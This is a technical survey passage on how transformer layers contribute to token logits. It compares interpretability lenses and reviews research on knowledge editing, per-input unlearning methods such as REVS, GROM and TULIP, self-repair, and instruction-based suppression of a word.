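GPT-2's final LayerNorm bias can cause the same mistake. The replication's correlation of 0.656 between this bias and log token frequency is consistent with *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023), which reports a rank correlation of 0.78 in GPT-2 Small. When they removed the bias, the divergence between that model's average predictions and the word frequencies in its training data rose from 0.14 to 0.83. In GPT-2 XL, it rose only to 0.17.

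All the lenses add this bias at every layer of GPT-2, because they all apply the final normalization. Subtracting it in GPT-2 Small moved the tracked token's median first-layer rank under the J-lens from 2,759 to 40,992, close to the bottom of the vocabulary. The logit lens still did better at every layer, so the bias doesn't explain the failed replication. But because of the bias, a high rank in a single reading is poor evidence of what a layer has computed.

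The small effect in GPT-2 XL doesn't show that its layers add a constant preference for common words. Even without such a preference, a model that predicted every text perfectly would produce "the" as often as the texts do. A match between average predictions and word frequencies is therefore not evidence of a token share.

The lenses differ in how much they add that no layer has written:

| Lens | Stand-in for the later layers | Constant added to every reading |
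|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Nothing | Final normalization bias, if the model has one |
| Tuned lens | A trained matrix and vector | The same bias, plus the effect of the trained vector |
| J-lens and R-lens | An average linear effect | Final normalization bias, if the model has one |

Early guesses of frequent words such as "the" are the most exposed to this problem because they depend on the tuned lens. We can check them with direct logit attribution, whose layer terms include neither the final bias nor a trained vector. If the first layers really favor "the", their centered contributions to its logit should be positive on average over many unrelated queries. This check would miss a preference that takes effect only through later layers.

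Evidence that doesn't depend on a lens is safer. Macocco and colleagues found the constant push towards words like "the" in the final vector itself, and removing the outlier dimensions changed what the models predicted. The patching experiments that support the query's role don't need a lens either. Ma and colleagues' counts of displaced answers do depend on the logit lens, although Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 have no final bias.

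Causal tests can guard against a misleading reading, but they test different things. Exchanging "Mars" for another planet and getting that planet's color shows that the activation contained query-specific information, since a constant preference for common words could not produce the new answer. Removing a direction entirely shows that the model uses it but, as with the outlier dimensions, can't separate a token share from a query-specific one. Subtracting only the average activation along the token's direction could separate the two if the token's final logit then fell relative to other tokens on queries where it is not a plausible answer. Subtracting a random vector of the same size would show how much of the fall comes from disturbing the activation in any direction.

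## Whether the same layers decide the answer for every query and every token

The layers where "Paris" gains its score should be much the same after any text if the output token drives the layer contributions, but may shift from one text to the next if the query does. A third possibility is that a model handles a given kind of task at fixed layers, regardless of the query or token. The published results seem to conflict, though much of the conflict comes from measuring different things. Research on multiple-choice questions and on knowledge editing has found layers that work for nearly every question, while an experiment on unlearning found that the decisive layer varies widely.

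### Multiple-choice letters

Wiegreffe and colleagues gave models the same questions several times, moving the right answer between options A, B, C and D. They used two standard benchmarks, HellaSwag and MMLU, and an easy test of their own in which the prompt states, for example, that corn is yellow and then asks for its color. They copied the residual stream at the last position from one version of a question into another to find which layers decide the answer.

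The key layers of Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, were largely the same across datasets. Layer 24 determined which answer letter the model chose on both the color questions and HellaSwag, though layers 22 and 23 also had a small effect on HellaSwag. Layers 26 and 29 then raised that letter's score the most on all three datasets, even though the model did much better on some datasets than on others.

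The pattern was also similar for all four letters in Olmo and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Qwen 2.5 1.5B was an exception at layer 20 of 28, where it had a fairly strong preference for "A". Wiegreffe and colleagues think this may reflect how common that token is in text. From layer 22 on, the four letters looked alike.

Moving the right answer from A to B changes its position in the list as well as its letter, so this result doesn't establish that the same layer handles every letter. Wiegreffe and colleagues also copied the state from a question labeled A to D into the same question labeled 1 to 4, with the right answer in the same position. In that test, the key layer was 29. They suggest that layer 24 may encode the position of the right option and layer 29 the symbol at that position. If so, layer 24 was the key layer for every letter because it encodes the option's position rather than its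 letter.

Unusual labels also delayed the decision. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, Olmo first gave noticeable probability to A, B, C and D, which were not in the prompt, then switched abruptly to the right symbols at layer 29. Qwen made the same switch at layer 23. The early preference for A to D looks like a token share, at least among multiple-choice questions. But the probabilities of A to D stayed negligible when the labels were 1 to 4. Either the preference depends on the labels in the prompt, or it persisted but higher scores for the digits hid it.

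### One editing layer for most facts

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) asked whether a single layer is good enough for editing many facts. They used R-ROME, which makes a small change to the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer. For every fact in five datasets, they tried the edit at each layer and recorded which layer worked best. They then compared these results with those from the single layer that worked best for the whole dataset, which they call a "golden layer".

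The table covers four of the datasets. Each cell gives the golden layer, then the percentage of the new answer's tokens that the model predicted correctly after that layer was edited, then the same percentage when the best layer for each fact was edited instead.

| Model | ZSRE | WikiBio | WikiRecent | Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 19: 99.9 / 100 | 19: 82.6 / 89.0 | 17: 98.9 / 99.7 | 18: 98.7 / 100 |
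| Llama 2 7B | 10: 96.7 / 96.9 | 13: 99.1 / 100 | 19: 97.9 / 99.0 | 4: 99.95 / 100 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 18: 97.6 / 99.97 | 13: 85.4 / 93.0 | 19: 97.9 / 99.9 | 35: 100 / 100 |

Choosing the best layer for each fact after seeing the results can never do worse than using a fixed layer, so the small gaps are good evidence that a fixed layer is enough. The difference was not statistically significant in 5 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. WikiBio was the main exception.

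Datta and colleagues conclude that golden layers depend on the model but largely not on the data. That is true of GPT-2 XL, where they all lie between layers 15 and 19, but in Gemma 3 they range from 13 to 35. This variation does little harm because many layers work almost equally well. On Counterfact, editing Gemma 3 at layer 8 instead of layer 35 still gave 99.4 percent. On ZSRE, three randomly chosen layers in Llama 2 averaged 95.8 percent, compared with 96.7 percent for the golden layer. Random layers did clearly worse in the other two models.

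The best layer also depends on what counts as success. For Gemma 3 on ZSRE, it was layer 18 for the original wording of the question, 40 for a paraphrase and 11 for leaving unrelated answers unchanged. A golden layer is therefore convenient for a certain kind of edit, but this is weak evidence that the model normally produces the answer there.

### Grafting a state into a model that never learned the fact

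Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, found much more variation. TULIP is an unlearning method that picks a layer separately for each input. It is based on an experiment with two copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers trained one copy on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and the other on the same data with 5 percent left out. Since the authors don't exist, the second copy had no other way to learn the missing facts.

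They then ran the second copy on the missing questions, one answer token at a time, giving it the correct answer up to that point. It predicted 61 percent of the tokens, presumably because many were ordinary words or followed from the words before them. When they replaced its residual stream at the last position of one layer with the vector from the first copy and let it finish the computation, it predicted 100 percent.

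A graft after the last layer would succeed almost automatically, because only the final normalization and the unembedding remain. What matters is how early the graft starts to work. For a query $q$ with answer token $t$, Kim and colleagues define the boundary as the first layer from which every later graft succeeds too:

$$\ell^\star(q) = \min\{\ell : \text{a graft at layer } k \text{ produces } t \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

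They call the computation up to this boundary *formation* and the rest *readout*. The boundary varied widely between inputs for tokens that the second copy couldn't predict by itself.

Suppose a researcher using ordinary activation patching restores part of the computation in a damaged run on "The Space Needle is located in", and the model answers "Seattle" again. The restored vector may have contained "Seattle", or it may only have helped later layers recall it. Kim and colleagues' experiment rules out recall by later layers, because the later layers of the second copy never learned the fact.

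However, layers still contribute after formation ends. The test checks only whether the right token ranks first in the end, and the readout layers may still supply most of that token's logit, as layers 26 and 29 did for the chosen letter in Olmo. If a model uses the same readout layers whenever its answer is "Paris", the late part of that token's profile could look the same across all those queries. The early part could still vary, and the late part would be missing from queries with other answers.

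Kim and colleagues also tested how well the logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens locate the boundary, using the answer token's logit at each layer. The logit lens best separated the layers before the boundary from those after it. The researchers suspect that the other two can predict the token before the model has finished forming it. But the comparison uses raw logits, so a lens whose scores rise with depth for every token would have an advantage.

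### Why the two results can both be right

The boundary in Kim and colleagues' experiment is the layer by which the existing answer is settled. It can be far from the best layer for an edit, where changing the weights can install a new answer. For example, two facts may form at layers 14 and 25, but an edit at layer 10 could still change both, provided the later layers carry the new answer to the output.

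The layer where a model recalls a fact can differ from the best layer to edit. Datta and colleagues cite earlier findings that causal tracing, the method in the Space Needle example, predicts editing success poorly, and their own results agree. On WikiBio, the layers chosen by causal tracing scored 68.9 percent in GPT-2 XL and 68.2 percent in Gemma 3, compared with 82.6 and 85.4 percent for the golden layers. Kim and colleagues found something similar for unlearning. When they had to use one layer for all inputs, their training objective worked best near the second-to-last layer. They attribute this to that layer covering the boundaries of more inputs.

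Neither study can separate the effect of the query from that of the output token, because the question and the answer both change with each fact. The wide spread of boundaries could mean that a model settles on the same token at different depths depending on the text. It could also mean that each token has a typical depth, or that the later tokens of a name form in earlier layers than the first one. For example, one invented author is called Hina Ameen, and "Ameen" is probably much easier to predict once "Hina" is in the text.

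Kim and colleagues' data could help answer this. Some tokens must appear in several of the missing answers, so one could group the boundaries by output token. If the boundaries varied as much for a single token as across all tokens, the variation would have to come from the query.

### Hundreds of sums and one boundary

Arithmetic makes it easier to vary the query and the answer independently, because many pairs of numbers have the same sum and the wording can stay the same for all of them. Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, studied additions such as "Calculate: 123+300 =" in Llama 3 8B, with sums from 200 to 999. The model represents each of these sums as a single token, so there are 800 possible output tokens.

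Yan copied the residual stream from one addition problem into another with a different sum. After any layer up to 16, copying only the vector at the last position never transferred the first problem's answer, while copying the vectors at all the other positions transferred it about 99 percent of the time. From layer 17 on, copying the last position's vector always transferred the answer, and copying the others almost never did.

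Removing attention gave a matching result. The model got almost every sum wrong without the attention blocks of layers 17 to 32, but still got at least 99.9 percent right when only those of layers 18 to 32 were removed. The attention block of layer 17 therefore seems to complete the transfer of information to the last position. Because the transfer rates jump from 0 to 100 percent, the boundary cannot differ between sums or pairs of numbers.

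Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a full table of queries and tokens, but it counts transferred answers and doesn't measure layer contributions. It also doesn't show that the model has worked out the sum by layer 17, because the vector at the last position might contain only the two numbers, which later MLP blocks then add. The receiving model can add, so this test has the weakness that Kim and colleagues avoided.

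Yan also studied how the last position represents digits. To find a direction for "the tens digit is 2", Yan compared the average vector for sums with that digit to the average for sums with other tens digits. Subtracting this direction and adding the one for 5 should turn 423 into 453. Such edits worked when the directions came from sums with the same hundreds digit as the sum being edited, but mostly failed otherwise. They worked again after Yan rotated the directions to fit the new group.

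The mismatch grew with depth. For a related set of directions, which encode the sum of the two ones digits, the average cosine similarity between groups fell from 0.94 at layer 17 to 0.41 at layer 28. A likely reason is that 453 and 553 are separate tokens with separate unembedding vectors, so the late layers have to write towards a different vector for each. The output token can therefore affect what a layer has to write even when the boundary is at the same layer for every token.

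Joshua Batson, a researcher at Anthropic, came closer to isolating the answer in a test on multiplication. He recorded the residual stream of the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B on many problems such as "7x24=168". He then averaged the vectors over problems with the same product and copied the average into a run on another problem. Averaging should blur details specific to one pair of numbers and keep what the problems share, including the answer. He also tried averages over all problems with a given digit in a given place, and vectors from a single problem.

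At layer 20, the model hardly ever produced the answer he had patched in. The probability of that answer rose over layers 22 to 24, at slightly different depths for different digits and numbers, and had leveled off by layer 24. The logit lens had barely begun to show the answer by that layer, so it lagged behind the causal effect, as it did in Olmo.

So different problems with the same answer produce states that have something usable in common within a narrow range of layers. That isn't evidence of a token share, because each average includes only problems with the same answer. Few pairs of numbers multiply to 168, so the average for a full product may also retain much about the individual problems. The averages by digit should retain less.

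### The same answer after different reasoning

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Past Is Not Past*, compared responses to the same math problem by recording the logit of the final answer's first token at every layer. They were developing a way to penalize a model during training for repeating the same kind of mistake, so they needed to sort wrong responses by the reasoning behind them. When the model produces the first token of its answer, the query includes the reasoning it has already written.

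In their example, the right answer was 1344. Three responses gave 1342, but only two of these were in the same group. The third was grouped with a response that gave 1351. Liu and colleagues conclude that the logits reflect the reasoning as well as the answer. The table gives some of their values for the four responses, with group A first.

| Layer | A: 1342 | A: 1351 | B: 1342 | B: 1342 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
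| 10 | −8.5 | −8.4 | −8.9 | −8.9 |
| 20 | −28.3 | −28.4 | −27.5 | −27.0 |
| 24 | −52.0 | −46.8 | −39.0 | −40.0 |
| 26 | −41.5 | −39.0 | −26.3 | −21.4 |
| 27 | −27.6 | −32.5 | −24.8 | −22.6 |
| 28 | 34.0 | 32.5 | 29.6 | 29.6 |

Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so the answers 1342 and 1351 both start with the token "1". All four columns therefore show the same output token after different texts, which is the comparison we want.

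The evidence here could support either interpretation. The four profiles have nearly the same shape, falling through most of the network and rising steeply at the end, so they would correlate very strongly. Yet at layer 26, the logits for two responses that gave the same answer differ by 20. The logits are not centered, though, and a score of −40 for the token the model is about to choose suggests that most of the fall is common to many tokens. Each reading also has its own scale. We would need the logits of rival digits at the same layers to know how much the shape or the difference affects the output.

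The evidence beyond this example is modest. Liu and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 sort 800 wrong responses by type of error, then checked how often their own grouping matched the model's on whether two responses belonged together. The best version matched on 61.2 percent of pairs. Putting every response in one group matched on 45.2 percent, so putting each response in its own group would have matched on about 55 percent.

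### Differences between models

These layer numbers all come from a few models and may not carry over to others. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three methods for changing a model's behavior, each on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier work had tried each method on only a handful of models.

One of the methods, DoLa, compares each token's probability at the last layer with its probability at an earlier one and favors the tokens that have gained the most. It depends on true answers rising differently from false ones. Da Silva and colleagues used the logit lens to follow both kinds of answer on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In models such as Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, both had low probabilities until late in the network and then rose sharply at the same layer. The timing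 of the rise therefore did not distinguish rival answers to the same query. Logits can differ at earlier layers without a visible difference in probabilities, but the result fits DoLa's poor performance. DoLa raised accuracy from 26 to 32 percent in the original Llama 7B, but it made no difference in Llama 3 8B and lowered accuracy from 44 to 39 percent in Qwen 2 72B.

Gemma 2 9B looked completely different in the logit lens, with a top-token probability of nearly 1 already in the early layers. This may be because its developers trained it to imitate another model's outputs. Da Silva and colleagues found no other design feature, such as the number of layers or vocabulary size, that explained the differences between models.

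In another test, they took the state at one layer from a prompt with five worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, and copied it into a prompt with no examples. The layer that worked best varied widely across models and across tasks within a model. Even with the best layer, the copied state recovered at least 90 percent of the five-example performance in only 35 percent of model-task pairs.

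The number of attention heads involved can also differ. In gemma-2b, most of the advantage of "Paris" over other capitals came through a single head. When Da Silva and colleagues built a vector for the capitals task from the outputs of selected heads in Mistral 7B v0.3, it had no effect until they included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512, half of the model's heads. The two experiments measure different things, since one splits up a single answer's score and the other transfers a whole task. But finding one decisive head or layer in a small model gives little reason to expect the same arrangement in another model.

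## Changing the weights to stop a specific output

Suppose a model is asked where a private person lives and answers "Paris", and its developer wants to stop this. The developer could lower the score of "Paris" on every query, which changes its token share. Or the developer could lower it only on queries about that person, which changes the query-specific share and should still let the model answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France.

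Lowering a token's logit by $c$ on every query divides its odds against any other token by $e^c$, so the token first loses its lead on the queries where that lead is smallest. If "Paris" leads its closest rival by 12 on the private question and by 6 on the question about France (invented numbers), a cut of 8 stops the model from answering "Paris" to the question about France but not to the private one, and a cut of 13 stops both. No cut of this kind stops only the private answer. The problem is likely to come up in practice, because models can be very sure of text they have memorized. A Llama 2 model used in *GROM* (Batorski, Spurek and Swoboda, 2026) assigned an average probability of about 99 percent per token to the answers it was supposed to forget.

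A change to the weights usually affects both shares. An edited neuron writes its new output vector on every query that activates it, so an edit meant for one question can affect others. The three methods below are forms of unlearning, which changes weights so that a model no longer produces or stores chosen information. All three use the unwanted token's unembedding vector, but they limit the change in different ways.

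### Lowering a token's rank in individual neurons

*REVS* (Ashuach, Tutek and Belinkov, 2024) presents a method meant to stop models from reproducing private strings such as email addresses. It targets only the two rarest tokens in each string, since the model can't reproduce the string without them.

To choose layers, REVS unembeds each MLP block's output on the prompt and keeps the layers where the target token ranks high. Within those layers, it takes the neurons that are most active on the prompt and selects the ones whose output vectors rank the token highest. It then rewrites each selected neuron's output vector $n$. With $W_U$ for the table of all unembedding vectors, and $W_U^\dagger$ for its pseudoinverse, which finds the vector that best fits a list of scores, the steps are

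$$v = W_U\,n, \qquad v_t \leftarrow \text{a low value}, \qquad n^* = W_U^\dagger\,v$$

A single pass achieves little. Llama 3 8B has about 128,000 tokens but vectors of only 4,096 numbers, so most lists of scores have no vector that matches them exactly. If we ask for the token's score to fall by $\Delta$, it actually falls by

$$\Delta \; u_t^\top (W_U^\top W_U)^{-1} u_t$$

and the factor after $\Delta$ averages only about 0.03 over the vocabulary. REVS keeps lowering the requested value until the token ranks low enough. Other tokens' scores shift too, because they share the same 4,096 dimensions.

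REVS selects neurons by their activity on one prompt, without measuring their activity on other prompts, so an edit may change the token share as well as the query-specific share.

Ashuach and colleagues tested REVS on email addresses and web addresses that models had memorized in training, and on invented social security numbers that they taught the models. The table shows the results for Llama 3 8B. "Suppressed" reaches 100 if, for every string, at least one of the two target tokens has dropped out of the top 100. "Others kept" is the percentage of similar, untargeted strings that the model still reproduced exactly. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two. For the social security numbers, it also includes a test on unseen prompts.

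| Data | Suppressed | Others kept | Combined | Best baseline, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security numbers | 98.9 | 82.2 | 89.6 | 37.0 |
| Email addresses | 59.7 | 65.7 | 62.4 | 50.3 |
| Web addresses | 78.2 | 30.9 | 44.3 | 28.0 |

REVS had a better combined score than all six baselines. The closest baseline in all three experiments was a constrained form of fine-tuning. But REVS had large side effects on similar text. After the edit for web addresses, the model lost more than two thirds of the addresses it should have kept. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 0.4 points in any of the experiments, so a general benchmark would not have revealed this damage.

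### Choosing layers by their contribution to the token

GROM, the method of Batorski and colleagues, uses direct logit attribution to choose layers. It measures what each MLP block adds to the correct next token on the text to forget, and subtracts the same average for the text to retain. If $o_{\ell,j}$ is the output of the MLP block in layer $\ell$ at position $j$, $g_j$ and $h_i$ are the correct next tokens in the two texts, and $r$ is the number of retained positions, the score is

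$$S_\ell = \frac{\sum_j \alpha_j\; u_{g_j}\!\cdot o_{\ell,j}}{\sum_j \alpha_j} \;-\; \frac{1}{r}\sum_i u_{h_i}\!\cdot o_{\ell,i}$$

GROM edits the run of neighboring layers with the highest average score. The weight $\alpha_j$ depends on how distinctive the token is:

$$\alpha_j = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{frequency of } g_j \text{ in the retained text}}{\text{frequency of } g_j \text{ in the text to forget}}\right)$$

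A name that appears only in the text to forget has a weight of 1. A token twice as common there as in the retained text has a weight of 0.5, and "the" has a weight near 0.

The score $S_\ell$ does not isolate the query-specific share, because its two averages cover different tokens. A layer that raised the logit of a forgotten name after every text would also score highly, since the second average measures only the tokens that come next in the retained text. Separating the shares would require scoring the forgotten name on both texts.

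The edit itself adds a matrix $P$ to the block's second weight matrix. The columns of $X_f$ and $X_r$ hold the neuron activations at the $s$ positions of the text to forget and the $r$ positions of the retained text, and the columns of $D$ hold the desired changes in the block's output. GROM minimizes

$$\frac{w_r}{r}\|P X_r\|^2 + \frac{w_f}{s}\|P X_f - D\|^2 + \mu\|P\|^2$$

The first term asks for no change on the retained text, the second asks for the changes in $D$, and the third keeps the edit small. This problem has an exact solution, so GROM needs no gradient training. Each column of $D$ points away from the unembedding vector of one unwanted token:

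$$d_j = -\beta\,\alpha_j\,\frac{u_{g_j}}{\|u_{g_j}\|}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength.

The edit therefore limits side effects in two ways. The first term of the objective protects queries whose activations resemble those on the retained text, and $\alpha_j$ protects tokens that the retained text also uses. When Batorski and colleagues set the retain weight $w_r$ to zero in one test, the model's utility score fell from about 0.6 to 0. When they set every $\alpha_j$ to 1, the overall score fell on all four benchmarks that use token suppression, and it fell from 55.5 to 42.1 on a set of BBC news articles. They attribute this to the loss of tokens that the model needs for the retained text.

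On TOFU, the questions about invented authors that Kim and colleagues also used, GROM narrowly had the best overall score in both versions tested (0.79 against 0.77 and 0.75 against 0.73). The baselines included gradient-based unlearning and four knowledge editing methods. The model's utility stayed at its original level.

The results on longer texts were less consistent. The table compares the original model, the edited model and a model never trained on the text to be forgotten.

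| | Original | GROM | Trained without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, passages reproduced | 58.3 | 15.7 | 20.8 |
| News, knowledge to retain | 54.3 | 26.4 | 53.8 |
| Harry Potter, passages reproduced | 99.6 | 2.4 | 14.3 |
| Harry Potter, knowledge to retain | 67.0 | 65.6 | 74.5 |

GROM had the best overall score among the unlearning methods on both texts, but on the news articles it removed half of the knowledge the model should have kept.

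Token suppression also has little effect when the answer is only a letter. For WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, GROM instead pushes the block's output in a random direction. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 73 to 29 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 65 to 55 percent.

### Removing the token's direction at a layer chosen for each input

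Kim and colleagues based TULIP on their grafting experiment, in which the layer that settles the answer varied between inputs. That experiment needed a second model that had never seen the data, which a developer usually won't have. TULIP instead uses the logit lens to estimate the layer, choosing the earliest one from which the unwanted token always ranks first.

Let $y$ be the normalized residual stream at that layer. TULIP trains the model to minimize the squared cosine between $y$ and the token's unembedding vector:

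$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{y \cdot u_t}{\|y\|\,\|u_t\|}\right)^2\right]$$

At the minimum, the two vectors are orthogonal and the token's logit under the lens is zero. The token could still be likely, because the other tokens' logits could be lower. With centered unembedding vectors, a logit of zero would at least be average, though the uncentered version worked well in Kim and colleagues' tests.

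Training changes only the layers up to the chosen one, but those layers may carry a finished answer to the output on another input. A second term limits the damage by keeping the residual stream on retained examples $q_r$ close to that of the original model, at every layer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{q_r}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|x_\ell(q_r) - x_\ell^{\text{ref}}(q_r)\right\|^2\right]$$

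This term preserves the scores of all tokens, including the suppressed one, on the retained examples. The suppressed token keeps its score on other queries only if this protection generalizes to them.

Kim and colleagues scored forgetting with the p-value of a statistical test that compares the edited model with one that never saw the data. A higher score is better because it means the test found less evidence of a difference between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, TULIP scored 0.97, 0.89 and 0.72 when they removed 1, 5 and 10 percent of TOFU, while the best of five baselines scored 0.84, 0.54 and 0.16. TULIP's utility stayed at 0.94 or above, the same level as in the model that never saw the data. But when they removed 10 percent from Llama 3.2 3B, TULIP scored 0.16 and LUNAR, which steers the model towards refusing, scored 0.37, although LUNAR had lower utility.

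The edited model's answers also looked natural. When asked for the name of a geology author, it replied "Anaya Jehangir" instead of "Hina Ameen". The model without the data gave the same wrong name.

On WMDP, TULIP lowered a Zephyr 7B model's accuracy from 42.7 to 26.7 percent on cybersecurity and from 64.7 to 37.0 percent on biology. MMLU accuracy hardly changed after the cybersecurity edit but fell from 58.9 to 52.8 percent after the biology edit. Removing a whole field of knowledge seems to harm a model's other abilities more than removing facts about a few invented people, whatever the method.

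### Is the suppressed token still available elsewhere?

A direct test would be to suppress "Paris" as the answer to a question about the private person and then ask the model for the capital of France. The main results for REVS, GROM and TULIP don't separate out questions whose correct answer is a suppressed token.

TULIP's tests on PISTOL, a set of questions about invented contracts, come closest. The model has to forget a sales contract between two companies that also appear in other contracts, so it still needs their names. In Llama 2 7B, TULIP's forgetting score was 0.80, against 0.25 for the best baseline. Its utility score was 0.81, against 0.87 for LUNAR. But the utility score averages over all the retained contracts and some general questions, so it might drop only a little if the model could no longer name the two companies.

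After a REVS edit to suppress social security numbers, Llama 3 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, fell from 47.8 to 44.2 percent. After the edit for email addresses, it fell by only 0.5 points. Ashuach and colleagues suspect that suppressing number tokens, which the model also needs for math problems, contributed to the larger drop. But the edit for social security numbers also suppressed its targets more strongly, so it may have done more damage overall. Comparing the model's scores on problems that need a suppressed number and equally hard problems that don't would help distinguish these explanations.

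GROM partly avoids the conflict by exempting shared tokens, but a secret made entirely of common words would then get almost no suppression.

### Localization and editing success

REVS and GROM both edit layers that promote the unwanted token, but Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that a similar rule for choosing layers failed for knowledge editing. They used causal tracing, which restores parts of a damaged run, to find where GPT-J stored each of 652 facts. They then edited each fact at several layers with ROME, which changes one MLP block, and compared the results.

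The choice of layer explained 94.7 percent of the variance in editing success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8 percent. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, facts with a stronger tracing effect were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13).

ROME's high success rate may explain part of this. It averaged over 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation between facts to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, including erasing a fact without replacing it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

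An edit at one layer may be able to override what other layers contribute, which makes sense if the layers' contributions are summed. If five layers each add 2 to the old answer's logit, an edit that makes another layer subtract 12 outweighs their total of 10, even if that layer contributed nothing before.

The results don't rule out choosing layers by direct attribution, because causal tracing measures something different and the experiments used short factual prompts and models of at most 6 billion parameters. Batorski and colleagues found that the layers GROM chose gave better scores than the same number of early or random layers on all four benchmarks. On the 10 percent version of TOFU, the scores were 0.747 for the chosen layers, 0.705 for random ones and 0.492 for early ones. However, they drew only one random set per benchmark, and the gap varied widely. GROM picks one set of layers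 for a whole dataset, so its success is compatible with Hase and colleagues' finding that differences between individual facts are a poor guide to choosing layers.

TULIP is a more direct challenge because it chooses a layer for each input and outperformed every fixed layer in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Choosing layers the same way in an older method, RMU, raised its forgetting score from 0.09 to 0.39. These comparisons used a single training run. Moving TULIP's chosen layer also changes how many layers training can modify, so the benefit may come partly from the size of the update, not just its location.

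### Later layers can compensate

A large contribution may also be a poor target because other layers can change their output when it is removed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss, which they call self-repair. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely token. If such a block lowers the score less when the token's lead shrinks, the token regains some of its score without any layer adding more to it.

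The final normalization can also make the removal of a component lower a logit by less than direct attribution predicts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) examines this effect. Suppose one component supplies 10 of a token's total dot product of 40, and the normalization scale $s$ is 20. The logit is 2, and the component's direct attribution is 0.5. If removing the component also shrinks the residual stream so that $s$ falls to 18, the logit becomes 30/18, or about 1.67. The logit has dropped by about 0.33, a third less than the direct attribution, although no other component's output has changed.

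Compensation also occurs in undamaged models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighboring layers write during ordinary runs. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had written, mostly in the first two thirds of the network. The average cosine similarity between neighbors was about −0.2, far from what unrelated vectors of this size would produce. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show the pattern.

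One experiment tested whether a layer's output causes the next layer's response by scaling that output before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer write more strongly in the opposite direction. Removing it often made the next layer write in the same direction as the missing output. Among the directions in which a layer writes most strongly, the next layer tends to cancel some almost completely and amplify others.

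Direct attribution lists a contribution and its reversal as separate amounts. If layer 12 adds 4 to an unwanted token's logit and layer 13 subtracts 3 in response, layer 12 looks like a good target, but removing its contribution might lower the final logit by only 1, because layer 13 would no longer subtract 3. Patrawala and colleagues measured whole vectors, not the logits of particular tokens, so how often this happens to a single token is unknown. The benchmark scores for REVS, GROM and TULIP already include any such compensation, or self-repair, because they come from running the edited models. Self-repair is mainly a reason not to predict the effect of an edit from layer contributions alone.

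### When the old answer returns

An edit can pass the usual tests and still fail on a different query. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited facts in Llama 3 8B and two Qwen2.5 models, for example to make the model name a new president of the United States. When the prompt also mentioned the old answer, the edited model often went back to it. Llama 3 did so 29 to 73 percent of the time across seven editing methods and three kinds of added text. Xie and colleagues built their dataset from cases where the problem had occurred, so these rates don't show how common it is among edits in general.

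The old answer returned mainly through attention in the later layers. Xie and colleagues copied the residual stream at the last position from a run with the added text into a run without it. Copying it in the later layers made the old answer more likely than the new one. They then disabled the attention heads whose output most clearly favored the old answer in the logit lens. In Llama 3 edited with ROME, the old answer's probability fell from 57 to 36 percent, while the new answer's rose only from 16 to 21 percent. Results were similar in the other models and with a second editing method, so these heads account for much, but not all, of the old answer's return.

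Xie and colleagues conclude that the heads contain the original knowledge. But the heads could instead be copying the old answer from the prompt, which would require no memory of the fact. Adding text about a third, unrelated answer would help distinguish these possibilities. If the model then gave that answer as often as it gave the old one, copying would be the better explanation.

In either case, the edit changed the answer to one query without lowering the old answer's score on every other query. Query-specific edits are meant to do this, but it also means a different query can bring the old answer back. Xie and colleagues found similar active heads in Llama 3.2 3B after unlearning, and suppressed information can sometimes be recovered. Lowering the score of the old answer's token on every query would make its return less likely, but the model would also lose the token on queries where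 it is the right answer.

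## What happens inside a model told not to say a word

A user can try to stop a model from saying a word without changing its weights, by adding an instruction such as "Do not use the word Paris". This is a clean test of how far the query can move a token's logit. The token share of "Paris" is the same with and without the instruction, so any change in its centered logit is query-specific. As with patching, the size of the token share remains unknown.

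### When the instruction works and when it fails

In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) ran this test on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Each of the 2,500 prompts had one natural one-word answer, such as "beans" after "Spill the". Rana kept a prompt only if another language model, not shown the answer, gave the same word. Rana measured the word's probability without any instruction to avoid it, then told Qwen not to say the word and sampled 16 answers per prompt.

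| Probability without the instruction | Prompts | Answers that used the forbidden word |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 1,004 | 5% |
| 20–40% | 165 | 14% |
| 40–60% | 146 | 21% |
| 60–80% | 282 | 22% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 44% |

Even when the model would almost certainly have said the word, the instruction prevented it more than half the time. These are averages, and results varied widely among prompts with the same starting probability.

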